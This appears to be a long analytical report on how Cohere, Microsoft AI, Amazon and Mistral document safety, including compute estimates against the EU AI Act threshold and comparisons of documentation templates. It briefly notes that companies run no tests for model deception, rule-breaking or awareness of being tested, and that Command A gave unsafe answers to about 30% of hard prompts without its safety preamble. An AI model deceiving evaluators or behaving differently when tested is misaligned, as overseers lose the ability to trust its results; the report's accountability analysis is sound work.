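This seems to fall short of Cohere's own promises. In the framework, the company said it would publish evaluation results and limitations for its models. It also said that it tests new versions on standard benchmarks such as BOLD, a set of prompts for detecting bias, and publishes the results. Cohere's *Command R and Command R+ Model Card* reports such results for an earlier generation, covering nearly 24,000 BOLD prompts. Unless the results for Command A+ are published somewhere less prominent, readers cannot check whether the model passed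 the bright line.

The bright line may not apply to some uses. Command A+ supports 48 languages and the earlier Command A models supported at most 23, so Cohere has no previous version to compare with in the other 25. It had published safety scores for Command A in only nine languages.

### The case for starting with customers

Cohere usually sells to known organisations under contract. On its own service, Cohere can watch for people trying to get harmful answers and close their accounts. Many customers run the models on private servers that only their staff can reach, and a bank or hospital has its own compliance department and reasons to monitor employees. Customers can also ask Cohere to help with further tests before they launch a product.

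Cohere's priorities make sense in that setting, because a biased hiring tool or a data leak is far more likely to harm a customer than an employee using the model to make a pathogen. Before major releases, Cohere also pays an independent company to try to break into the software packages it uses to deliver its models to customers.

Cohere's models also trail the leaders. The Decoder reported that Command A+ scored just under 37 on Artificial Analysis's general index, about level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Medium 3.5. People can download the Gemma and Mistral models, so Cohere can defend publishing its weights as Mistral can, on the grounds that similar help was already available. This defence applies whoever the users are.

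### The case against

Cohere writes that it has no access to customers' data or computers when they run its models themselves. This reduces the risk to customers' data, but it also prevents Cohere from seeing misuse. Cohere leaves monitoring to the customer.

The larger problem is that Cohere also publishes the weights. Cohere admits in the Command A report that when others run the downloaded model, "we lack control of the preamble structure and deployment context". The safety modes work through the preamble, which is the opening set of instructions. Cohere therefore rightly tested the model without one, and Command A gave unsafe answers to about 30% of the difficult prompts.

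Command A and Command A Reasoning at least came with conditions: users had to share contact details, follow an acceptable use policy and avoid commercial use. A licence would not have deterred a criminal, but the form created a small obstacle and a record. The conditions also meant that the public copies were for researchers, so the framework's description of users as employees working under company rules did not fit the people who downloaded them.

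Cohere dropped most of this for Command A+. According to VentureBeat, it was the company's first release under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use and modification. On the documentation page, Cohere applies its usage policy to its own deployments and lists only the Apache licence for downloaded copies. The most compressed version runs on a single high-end Nvidia chip, and its model card has no access form. Hugging Face at one point counted 86,408 downloads of that version in a month, compared with 1,615 for Command A Reasoning, though such counts can include repeat and automated downloads.

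People can also use the model without downloading it. Cohere offers a free public demo on Hugging Face and opened its API to all users at launch. Cohere accepts that a consumer chatbot carries different risks, and a free public chat page is hard to tell apart from one. By its own method, Cohere should have reassessed likelihood for this audience. The severity of malware or child abuse material would have stayed the same, but Cohere would no longer have had its reason for calling them unlikely. It does not appear to have published a new assessment.

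The remaining argument is that the models are too weak to matter, and Amazon's results cast some doubt on it. Judging by its results against Claude Haiku 4.5, Nova 2 Lite is roughly as capable as Command A+. This comparison is rough because it relies on general benchmarks, and the two models may differ in what they know about weapons. Still, Nova 2 Lite gave enough help with planning a radiological attack that Amazon strengthened its filters, and people who download Command A+ can run it without filters.

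Amazon's study is also relevant to Cohere's principle of concentrating on risks that it can measure today. In February 2025 Cohere could argue that nobody had properly measured help with weapons, but Amazon reported an effect in January 2026, four months before Cohere released Command A+. Cohere could reply that Amazon described the study too briefly for anyone to rely on it. Even so, Cohere could have collected some evidence of its own by running public tests of hazardous knowledge on Command A+ and Gemma 4, to see whether the new model scored higher than one that people could already download.

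Business risks are a fair substitute for catastrophic ones in Command models that customers run privately or under contract, provided that Cohere publishes its test results. They are a poor substitute when the weights are public. The models' modest rank makes a disaster less likely, but Cohere assumes this and has not tested it.

### Cohere on the ten-row checklist

The marks for Command A are based on the main text of its technical report, and the marks for the other two models are based on their model cards, documentation pages and launch posts. The marks don't take into account the separate summary of Command A+'s training content.

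| Row | Item | Command A | Command A Reasoning | Command A+ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Architecture and size | Yes | Yes | Yes | Parameter counts and network design for all three |
| 2 | Training data | Partly | Partly | Partly | Types of source and filtering for Command A and A+; only languages and an end date for Reasoning |
| 3 | Capability benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Other companies' models for comparison with the first two; mostly Cohere's own with A+ |
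| 4 | Misuse and over-refusal rates | Yes | Yes | No | Detailed tables for Command A; one chart for Reasoning |
| 5 | Red-teaming | No | No | No | Cohere describes its methods in the framework but gives no results for these models |
| 6 | Dangerous-capability evaluations | No | No | No | No tests on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or AI research |
| 7 | Finding against thresholds | No | No | No | The framework has no threshold for severe risk |
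| 8 | The model's own conduct | No | No | No | No tests for deception, rule-breaking or awareness of being tested |
| 9 | Named outside testers | No | No | No | The framework names NIST, the US standards agency, and Humane Intelligence as possible red-teamers, but not for any of these models |
| 10 | Safeguards and release decision | Partly | Partly | Partly | Safety modes for all three, but no reasons for judging the weights safe to publish |

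Command A+ does worse than Command A on row 4 and no better on any other row, although it is the most capable of the three and the easiest to obtain.

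## Whether these models count as frontier models

Cohere justifies leaving out weapons tests partly by its models' modest rank, and the other three companies could make the same argument. The argument works only if people agree on what a frontier model is. The Seoul signatories defined one by comparison with rival models. European legislators added a threshold for training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, and some companies have written triggers into their own safety frameworks. MAI-Thinking-1 is the easiest of the four companies' models to check, because Microsoft published enough about its training for an outsider to calculate the compute.

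### Seoul's comparison with the best models

In the copy on AGORA, the commitments cover only frontier AI, which they define as very capable general-purpose AI that handles many kinds of task and does at least as well as "the most advanced models".

The signatories did not settle which tests to use, how close counts as a match, or when to compare. On a strict reading, few if any of the four companies' models would qualify. Microsoft AI writes in its technical report that MAI-Thinking-1 "does not lead the field". But the strict reading would mean that the four, along with IBM and Samsung, signed a pledge about models they did not make, which is very unlikely to be what the two governments intended. A looser reading, in which a model need only keep up with the leaders on some important tasks, would include Ergo, which narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on two of Amazon's four tests.

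The standard for a frontier model also rises over time. Ergo scored higher than the leaders' previous generation on Amazon's own software tasks, so it would have had a better claim to being a frontier model a few months earlier. A model's danger does not necessarily fall as much as its rank. A model that could help someone plan an attack when it was the best available can still do so after better ones appear, though it adds less to the help people can already get. Amazon's radiological finding, for example, was about Nova 2 Lite, which was never its strongest model.

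### The AI Act's 10^25 operations

The AI Act uses nearly the same comparison. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes this for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

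Once a model has this status, its provider must evaluate it (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce risks at European level, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Openly licensed models with this status also lose their usual exemptions, which matters to Mistral and Cohere. Many of the provider's obligations overlap with the ten-row checklist, but the results go to regulators.

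A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the Commission's guidelines require it to prove this and advise it to submit benchmark scores. The Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that the model lacks it. The Seoul text lets a company say that its model is less capable without proving it.

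### The estimate for MAI-Thinking-1

For most language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. It then does about four more per parameter to calculate how to adjust each one.

The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models do not, so for them P should be the active count. The sum for MAI-Base-1, the base model that Microsoft later turned into MAI-Thinking-1, goes as follows:

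- **P:** 34.7 billion active parameters, or 3.47 × 10^10.
- **D:** 30 trillion tokens in the main phase, then 3.4 trillion and 150 billion in two later phases. The total is 33.55 trillion, or 3.355 × 10^13.
- **Compute:** 6 × 3.47 × 10^10 × 3.355 × 10^13 ≈ 7.0 × 10^24 operations.

This is about 70% of the threshold. Using all 962 billion parameters in the formula, instead of only the active ones, would give nearly 2 × 10^26, far above the threshold, but would count computation the chips never performed.

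The guidelines also allow a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Microsoft AI used 8,192 chips in the main phase, puts each one's peak at 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, and reports reaching about 20% of it. Overhead took 51 hours, a tenth of the run, leaving about 459 productive hours. These figures give 6.8 × 10^24 operations for the main phase, which is close to the first method's 6.2 × 10^24 given how rough the inputs are. The guidelines accept an error of 30%, and adding that much to 7.0 × 10^24 gives 9.1 × 10^24, still below the threshold.

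### What the estimate leaves out

Both methods cover only the base model. Microsoft then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from graders' scores. The technical report does not appear to give a total for this stage, but it describes the largest job, which ran on 4,864 newer Nvidia chips. Of these, 4,096 generated attempts and 768 updated the model.

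The stage would need to add about 3 × 10^24 operations to take the model over the threshold. If these chips had the same peak speed as those in the main run and also reached 20% of it, the whole job would perform that many operations in about two weeks, while the 768 updating chips alone would need about three months. Two weeks is probably too short, because generating text usually uses a chip less efficiently than training does. Even so, the classification could depend on whether the computation used to generate attempts counts.

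Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples they discard. Microsoft generated 16 attempts at each problem, dropped the problem if the model succeeded too often or too rarely, and otherwise continued to 128 attempts. If those attempts are synthetic data, the compute for all of them counts, including attempts at dropped problems.

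Other parts of the guidelines would lower the total. Providers need not count evaluations, red-teaming, failed experiments, or the training of reward models and of "parent" models that they distil into a new one. Microsoft trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for agentic work, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then taught a single model to imitate their answers. If the specialists are parents, most of the reinforcement learning is left out of the total. But the guidelines treat everything a provider builds on one pre-training run as the same model, and all three specialists started from MAI-Base-1. Counting them seems closer to the general rule, since their training contributed to the final model's abilities.

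MAI-Thinking-1's status is therefore uncertain from the public evidence. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the European Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. Any further training between the June preview and the August launch in Europe would also add to the total.

Compute is an imperfect measure of ability because engineers keep learning to train equally capable models with less of it. Microsoft AI reports that its final design was 1.69 times as efficient as its first version for the same family of chips, meaning that the older design would have cost 1.69 times as much to train to equal quality. If that gain holds at full scale and applies to the number of operations, an equally capable model on the older design would have needed about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, enough to cross the European threshold.

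### The other companies' models

Even without a token count, the formula can give the number of training tokens that would put a model over the threshold. The last column assumes that each company trained on as many tokens as Microsoft did, which may be far off. None of the figures includes reinforcement learning.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 | Compute at 33.55 trillion tokens |
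|---|---|---|---|
| Command A+ | 25 billion | 67 trillion | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 34.7 billion | 48 trillion | 7.0 × 10^24 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 41 billion | 41 trillion | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 or 52 billion | 34 or 32 trillion | 9.9 × 10^24 or 1.05 × 10^25 |
| Ergo | 55 billion | 30 trillion | 1.11 × 10^25 |

Ergo would be over the threshold. Whether Large 4 would be depends on which published parameter count is right. Amazon gives no parameter count for Nova, so the same calculation can't be done for it.

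Of the four companies, Mistral states a classification most plainly. It applies the label "General Purpose AI Model" to the base and finished versions of Large 3 and to Medium 3.0, 3.1 and 3.5. Neither page on its legal site has a systemic-risk label. This suggests that Mistral considers these models to be below the systemic-risk threshold, but the general-purpose label would also apply to models above it. The pages give no compute figure that would settle the matter.

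Mistral lists Medium 3.1 as an "Update" to a model from May 2025 and Medium 3.5, from April 2026, as a "Model Version". If all three came from one pre-training run, their compute is added together under the guidelines, and a model that began well under the threshold could cross it through later training. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch, so its compute count starts at zero, but it is the Mistral model in the table closest to the threshold.

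Microsoft and Cohere have published summaries of their training data, but readers cannot tell from these how the companies classify their models. Every provider of a general-purpose model in Europe must publish such a summary, whether or not the model has systemic risk.

### Who the rules were meant for

The independent experts who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter would probably have some sympathy for a company just over the 10^25 threshold. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text, they write that they had assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that the threshold may soon capture hundreds of models, and they want the Commission to raise it, create a fast way to contest it, or limit enforcement to risks specific to the most capable models.

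That supports lighter duties for a model like Command A+, but it is a weaker case for Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would fill only three of the places, so even a list of ten providers would have to include many from the second tier.

The companies' own triggers do not settle the question either. The 10^26 compute trigger in Microsoft's 2025 framework was about 14 times the estimated compute for MAI-Base-1. The 2026 version refers instead to laws such as the AI Act, so whether MAI-Thinking-1 was in scope could depend on how reinforcement learning is treated. Amazon's tests of Nova 2 Lite suggest that it does not reserve such tests for models that match the leading ones. Neither Cohere nor Mistral seems to have published a trigger based on capability or compute.

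### "Frontier" as a sales claim

Companies use the word "frontier" more freely when they address customers. Amazon advertised the first Nova models as having "frontier intelligence". On its product page, Microsoft AI calls MAI-Thinking-1 a "medium-sized" model and the "most cost-efficient frontier-class model in its tier". The software directory SourceForge describes Mistral Medium 3.1 as "frontier-class", though the wording may not be Mistral's. Mistral's legal site lists the same model without a systemic-risk label.

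The scores in Microsoft's technical report give context for the term "frontier-class." The figures for rival models come from their developers' own publications, and a dash means the report gives no figure.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line work | 46.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 75.1 |
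| SWE-Bench Verified, software engineering | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | – |
| SWE-Bench Pro, harder software engineering | 52.8 | – | 53.4 | 57.7 |

Microsoft's product page shows the model's results table as an image, with a text description for readers who cannot see it. According to that description, which software may have written, the model "scores highest in most benchmarks". In the technical report's table, which has eight benchmarks and the same rivals plus one more, the model leads on none.

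Cohere's Command A+ is easier to place than Ergo or Mistral Large 4. It scored about the same on Artificial Analysis's general index as Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from an earlier generation. Ergo and Large 4 both did much worse than the leading models on Amazon's scientific tasks, but Ergo kept up with them on software engineering and Large 4 did well on cybersecurity.

### Claiming the frontier and disclaiming it

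A company accused of inconsistency can reply that "frontier" means different things to buyers and regulators. Buyers may take it to mean the best model available at a given price or size, and Microsoft's phrase "in its tier" suggests this meaning. Regulators use it for the models in which new dangers first appear. A company can lead in one sense and trail in the other, and the comparatively low compute behind MAI-Thinking-1 is consistent with that.

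The reply is fair for a phrase like "frontier-class", which is too vague to test. It fails when a company claims to match a named leading model, because the Seoul text and the AI Act both concern models that match the most advanced ones. Microsoft advertises MAI-Thinking-1 as competitive with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. If the model crossed the 10^25 threshold and Microsoft contested its status, the Commission would take benchmark scores into account, and a chart Microsoft made for customers could weaken its case.

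A company that says its model is not a frontier model for safety purposes would therefore need to show that the model trails in the dangerous areas. An average across many tests would not be enough, because a model could trail overall but match the leaders in cybersecurity, as Arthur Mensch has claimed for Mistral's models. Scores on a few public tests of hazardous knowledge and hacking, shown beside a leading model's scores, would provide much of the evidence. Amazon published such tests without the leaders' scores, and Microsoft left out the weapons tests for MAI-Thinking-1.

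Specialised models are the hardest to classify. Seoul's definition covers only models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and the AI Act's duties apply only to general-purpose models, so a model that did nothing except find and exploit software flaws could outperform every rival and fall outside both. Microsoft published a European training-data summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which suggests that it accepted that the model was general-purpose. If Microsoft took the opposite view of MAI Cyber 2 Flash, it could advertise the model as equal to Astra in cybersecurity and still argue that it was not a frontier model under either definition.

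## Where the templates came from

Microsoft's training-data summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash follows a form that European law prescribes. The four companies may have taken the layout of other documents from the same rules, from the leading laboratories' system cards, or from the catalogue pages on which cloud companies sell models. Matching field names are useful evidence of a shared source, because companies working independently would rarely choose the same unusual labels and put them in the same order.

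### What providers record on the European form

The Model Documentation Form is part of the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Kroet (2025), writing for Euronews on 1 August 2025, named Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral among the first 26 or so signatories. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists those three and Cohere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed.

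Signatories have to record all the information listed on the form, but they may use their own layout. In the European Commission's final text, the form has eight sections: general information, model properties, distribution and licences, use, the training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. Providers tick boxes, enter numbers or write short descriptions. The recommended length is 20 words for the model's architecture and 400 for the main steps of training. The recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words, or perhaps eight pages, compared with 217 pages for Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

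There is no field for test results. A provider describes the uses it intends or prohibits, but does not have to record how often the model helps with harmful requests or whether testers got past its safeguards. The field closest to safety covers how the provider looked for unsuitable training data, such as child sexual abuse material. A provider could fill it in thoroughly without testing the finished model.

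The form leaves out dangers because it is meant to help companies use a model and regulators check compliance. Companies that build products on someone else's model, which the Code calls downstream providers, need to understand the model and meet their own legal duties. The Code covers severe risks in its safety and security chapter, which applies only to systemic-risk models. Providers of those models send the EU's AI Office a risk report before putting a model on the market, and publish summaries of these reports only "as necessary". *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web edition, reproduces these commitments.

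### Who may see the answers

Each field has boxes for three audiences: the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers. Model providers should give downstream companies the information marked for them without waiting for a request, and should normally answer further questions within 14 days. Regulators must request their information, state a legal basis, ask only for what they strictly need, and keep the answers confidential. There is no box for the public, and the Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the information.

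The audiences also get different levels of detail. The AI Office can obtain the number of parameters to two significant figures, while national authorities and downstream companies get a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. For training compute, the AI Office gets two significant figures, national authorities get an order of magnitude, and downstream companies get no figure. Microsoft, as a signatory that sells MAI-Thinking-1 in Europe, should therefore have a compute figure on file that bears on whether the model passed 10^25 operations, but neither its customers nor the public has a right to see it.

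Like the draft, the final Code exempts providers from keeping this documentation for models that have a qualifying open-source licence and no systemic risk. The exemption makes sense for size and architecture, which anyone can work out from the weights. It makes less sense for training data, which nobody can recover from the model, though these providers must still publish the separate summary of training content. Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo have estimated compute near 10^25, so even if their licences qualify, the exemption could depend on an uncertain calculation.

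### The fields side by side

The table compares labels from the form with those in documents from three of the companies and in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The Azure column comes from *Cohere Command R*, Microsoft's catalogue page for an older Cohere model. Microsoft last updated the page in August 2025. A dash means the document has no matching label.

| European form | Azure catalogue page | Command A+ page | MAI-Thinking-1 card, June 2026 | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash card |
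|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal name for the model provider | Provider | Name of the model provider | – | Developer |
| Release date | – | Release Date | – | Release date |
| Union market release date | – | – | – | Release date in the EU (if different) |
| Model dependencies | – | Model dependencies | – | Model dependencies |
| Model architecture | Model architecture | Model architecture | Model architecture | Model architecture |
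| Input modalities | Input formats | Input modalities | Input formats | Inputs; Input formats |
| Total model size | – | Model Size | – | Parameters |
| Distribution channels | Distribution channels | Distribution and Technical Integration | Distribution channels | Distribution channels |
| Additional assets | Additional assets | – | Additional assets | Additional related assets |
| Acceptable Use Policy | Acceptable use policy | – | Acceptable use policy | Acceptable use policy |
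| Required hardware | – | Required Hardware | – | Technical requirements and integration guidance |
| Training time | Training time | – | Training time | Training dates |
| – | Sample JSON response | – | Sample JSON response | – |
| – | Safety evaluations | – | – | Safety evaluation and red-teaming |
| – | Known limitations | – | – | Known limitations |

The leading laboratories' system cards have little in common with most of these rows, because they contain few of the facts needed for the European form and discuss at length risks that the form does not cover. Google's shorter model cards are closer, since they cover data processing, hardware, software and acceptable uses. Of the four companies' documents, Amazon's threshold evaluations of Nova most resemble a system card.

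### Cohere's page and the European form

Cohere's documentation page for Command A+ gives the provider's name, the release date and any dependencies, then the model's architecture, inputs, outputs and size. Distribution, integration requirements, and training and data come next. The page follows the form's order, apart from a few gaps and one reversed pair (software comes before hardware).

The "Model dependencies" entry makes coincidence unlikely. On the form, it means other general-purpose models that the provider modified to make the one being documented, and providers should write "N/A" if there are none. Cohere uses the same label, followed by "N/A". Azure's catalogue page has no such field.

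Cohere's omissions fit too. It leaves out the number of training tokens, the compute, the energy used and the evidence that a copy of the model is authentic, all of which the form reserves for regulators. Most of what it includes is information that downstream companies should receive. The main exception is its account of how it trained the model, which is also reserved for regulators, but Cohere describes each of the two stages in a single sentence. The page looks like a public version of what Cohere would owe the companies that build on its models. Those companies are also its customers, so it is hard to tell how much of the page is due to legal duty and how much to customer demand.

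Cohere probably didn't have to publish most of this. Command A+ has an Apache 2.0 licence and appears to be well below the systemic-risk threshold, so the open-source exemption should apply. Cohere also offers the model commercially through its own service, Model Vault, and may have wanted one page for both open-source and commercial users. It left out safety results, which the form does not cover.

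### Microsoft's cards for MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Cyber-1-Flash

The June card for MAI-Thinking-1 follows the cloud catalogue's template. It opens with a passage headed "Direct from Azure models", in which Microsoft promises simple billing, secure management, easy switching between models and cost control. Nearly the same text appears on Microsoft's *Cohere-command-a-plus-05-2026*, the Azure page for Command A+. The only real difference is the platform's name, which is Microsoft Foundry in one and Azure AI Foundry in the other.

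The MAI-Thinking-1 card and the Command R page also have the same eleven consecutive headings, in the same order, from "Technical specs" to "Additional assets". Six fields on the MAI card contain only the sentence "The provider has not supplied this information". That sentence appears 17 times on the Command R page, where it makes sense because Microsoft is describing another company's model.

Even models from OpenAI, a leading laboratory, have these blanks. *OpenAI Fields*, a reference page for Aspire, Microsoft's toolkit for building cloud applications, reproduces catalogue text for the image model DALL-E 3, with the same headings and the same sentence under them. An empty catalogue field is therefore weak evidence about what a company has published elsewhere. Microsoft has also moved some models to a simpler layout. Its page for Command A, *cohere-command-a*, has the "Direct from Azure"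 label, a description and a few quick facts such as the input type and context window, but not the stock sentence.

The catalogue template explains the blanks better than it explains the missing safety results. The Command R page has headings for "Safety evaluations", "Known limitations" and "Out of scope use cases", but the MAI-Thinking-1 card has none of them. Microsoft may have changed the template in the ten months between the two documents. If it did not, somebody removed the headings where a reader would have looked for dangerous-capability tests, or for a statement that there were none.

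Parts of the catalogue template may come from European law. "Training, testing and validation" on the Command R page closely resembles the form's heading on "data used for training, testing, and validation". The page also has a field for a "public data summary", which the AI Act requires. Microsoft last updated the page in August 2025, the month the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Microsoft may have wanted to give its suppliers a place for the information their customers would need, but this is a guess, since the update date does not show when Microsoft added a particular heading.

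The card for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash shows the influence of the law much more clearly. Microsoft names the developer as an Irish subsidiary with a Dublin address, includes a field for a separate EU release date, and gives an email address for AI Act requests. Signatories of the Code have to publish a contact for such requests. Microsoft also lists the Irish subsidiary as the "authorized representative", but under the Act a representative acts for a provider based outside the EU, so a provider based in Dublin would not need one. The confusion suggests that Microsoft added these details to an existing card to meet legal requirements.

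The rest of the card has other origins. One field still contains the catalogue's stock sentence. The account of red-teaming resembles the leaders' practice but includes few results. The term "out-of-scope use cases" comes from the model cards that Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019. Much of the vocabulary is therefore older than the Code and the Azure catalogue.

A Microsoft web page about its responsible AI programme lists "new templates for transparency documentation" among the company's achievements for 2025–2026. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) explains that these documents are cards for applications and cloud platforms, of which the company had published 20 since January 2026. Neither source connects the templates to the MAI model cards, so they are only indirect evidence of how Microsoft designed those cards.

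There is better evidence that law influenced Microsoft in general. The company says it reviewed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws when it rewrote its Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says the company accelerated its preparations for new regulation, including the AI Act, in 2024.

### Amazon and Mistral

The form is harder to find in what Amazon and Mistral publish. Amazon organises its Nova technical reports around benchmarks, training and safety work, and Mistral's card for Large 3 is mostly sample code. If Mistral uses the European form, it would likely be in the archive on its legal site.

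Neither company has to publish its form, and both could have complete documentation that they give only to customers and regulators. The lack of European headings in their public documents is therefore poor evidence that they ignored the Code.

### What the dates allow

A template can only have influenced documents that came after it, or after drafts that the company could have seen.

| Date | Event |
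|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI publishes its GPT-4 system card |
| November 2024 | Drafting of the Code's transparency chapter is public |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere publish safety frameworks |
| March 2025 | The Model Documentation Form appears in the Code's third draft |
| July 2025 | Final Code; Amazon's evaluation of Nova Premier |
| August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin; Command A Reasoning |
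| May 2026 | Command A+ |
| June 2026 | MAI-Thinking-1 |
| July 2026 | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash |
| August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce the duties for new models |

AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) gives the November date. The chair and vice-chair of the transparency group introduced the form in the March draft, *Commitments by Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), so that signatories could record everything in one place. According to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement for new models starts one year after the duties began, and enforcement for existing models starts two years after.

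The explanation that best fits Amazon is that it imitated the leaders. It published its framework five months before the final Code, and the Nova Premier evaluation tests the model against that framework's thresholds. Those tests could not have come from the European form, which has no field for them. Krishna and colleagues also compare their paper to a system card, which is more direct evidence of imitation than similar headings. The Code's safety chapter could have influenced the Nova 2 Lite evaluation of January 2026, but by then Amazon already had its own method.

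Microsoft added European details to its model documents over the summer as European deadlines arrived, as one would expect if the law were the cause. The MAI-Thinking-1 card, published in June, has no European release date. The MAI-Cyber-1-Flash card came out with the European fields on 27 July, six days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. Microsoft published the training-data summary for MAI-Thinking-1 in August, when that model launched in Europe.

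The timing is less clear-cut for Cohere. It released Command A Reasoning in August 2025, the month the duties began, with a documentation page of only a few lines. The layout that resembles the form appeared nine months later, with Command A+. Cohere may have needed time to adapt, or customers preparing for enforcement may have started asking for the information. The form still came first, and the matching "N/A" makes it hard to believe that Cohere designed the layout independently.

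Companies can also influence regulators. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers. Companies were describing architectures and intended uses long before the Code's documentation form existed, so the drafters may have adopted those fields from them. A shared heading such as "Model architecture" is therefore very weak evidence of who copied whom. "Model dependencies" and a separate EU release date are much better evidence that a company followed the form, because companies have little reason to include them without the European rules.

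### Why a template does not explain an omission

Even a certain match would show only where a company found its headings, not why it added nothing more. Companies can go beyond a template, as Microsoft did when it added red-teaming to the MAI-Cyber-1-Flash card. Amazon signed the same Code and published scores on hazardous biology.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code too, and still publish system cards of up to several hundred pages. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because their strongest models come under the safety chapter. But OpenAI was publishing system cards more than two years before those duties began, and even now the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, "as necessary". The law therefore cannot explain most of what these three companies publish about danger, and it is a weak excuse for another company not to publish such information.

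Cohere's safety reporting declined after Command A, but two Cohere releases are too few to show that the form caused the change. Filling in the form may have displaced safety reporting, since a company with limited staff might put its effort into documentation with legal force. However, the decline began with Command A Reasoning, before Cohere adopted the new layout. Mistral's card for Large 3 has no safety results either, and it does not follow the form.

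Cohere's internal instructions to the writers of those pages would be better evidence than the pages. If those instructions aren't available, companies could label which parts of a document they wrote to meet a legal duty. Cohere does this once, on the Command A+ page, where the link to its training summary includes the number of the AI Act article that requires the summary.

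## How outside raters score the documentation

Outside raters have graded some of the companies' documentation and the policies behind it. Stanford University scored Amazon and Mistral on openness, and the Future of Life Institute graded Mistral on safety. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, graded how Amazon and Microsoft describe their training data.

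### Stanford's index of openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they tell the public about themselves and their main model. Its 100 indicators cover 15 areas, including how a company acquired its training data, how much computing it used and how it monitors the model after release. The third and latest edition dates from December 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it as current in October 2026. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Earlier editions covered Cohere in 2023 and Microsoft in 2024, but the 2025 edition covers neither.

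The scores below come from Aigazine's *IBM Hits 95 on AI Transparency Index While Industry Average Drops*, and the models come from Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

| Company | Model | Score, 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Down by fewer than 10 points |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Down by fewer than 10 points |
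| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Down by fewer than 10 points |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Down 14 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 18 | Down 37 |

Amazon scored just below the average of about 41 but above OpenAI. Of the 13 companies, only xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lower than Mistral.

Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, the largest drop of any company, but Stanford University (2025) cautions that the researchers changed their criteria in 2025. They added indicators and made several old ones stricter. That probably explains part of the drop, but not most of it, since Amazon, Google and Anthropic faced the same new criteria and lost fewer than 10 points each.

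Mistral also stopped cooperating. It prepared its own report for the 2024 edition, but Stanford's team had to write the 2025 one, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The same thing happened with Anthropic, which still got the highest score in the table. Anthropic's long system cards gave the team plenty to draw on, so refusing to cooperate may lower a company's score more when it publishes little.

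The choice of model lowered Mistral's score too. Stanford scored Medium 3, whose weights Mistral had not released, and gave it no points for basic facts such as size and architecture. The card for the open-weight Large 3 lists the model's size and would probably have earned some points there.

The leading laboratories share some of the gaps in Amazon's and Mistral's documents. Amazon, Google and OpenAI all scored zero for basic information about their models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists Amazon, Mistral and all three leading laboratories among the ten companies that disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact.

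### The Future of Life Institute's safety grades

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute's staff collected the evidence, partly through a survey of the companies. Each expert gave letter grades in the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F.

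| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | F |
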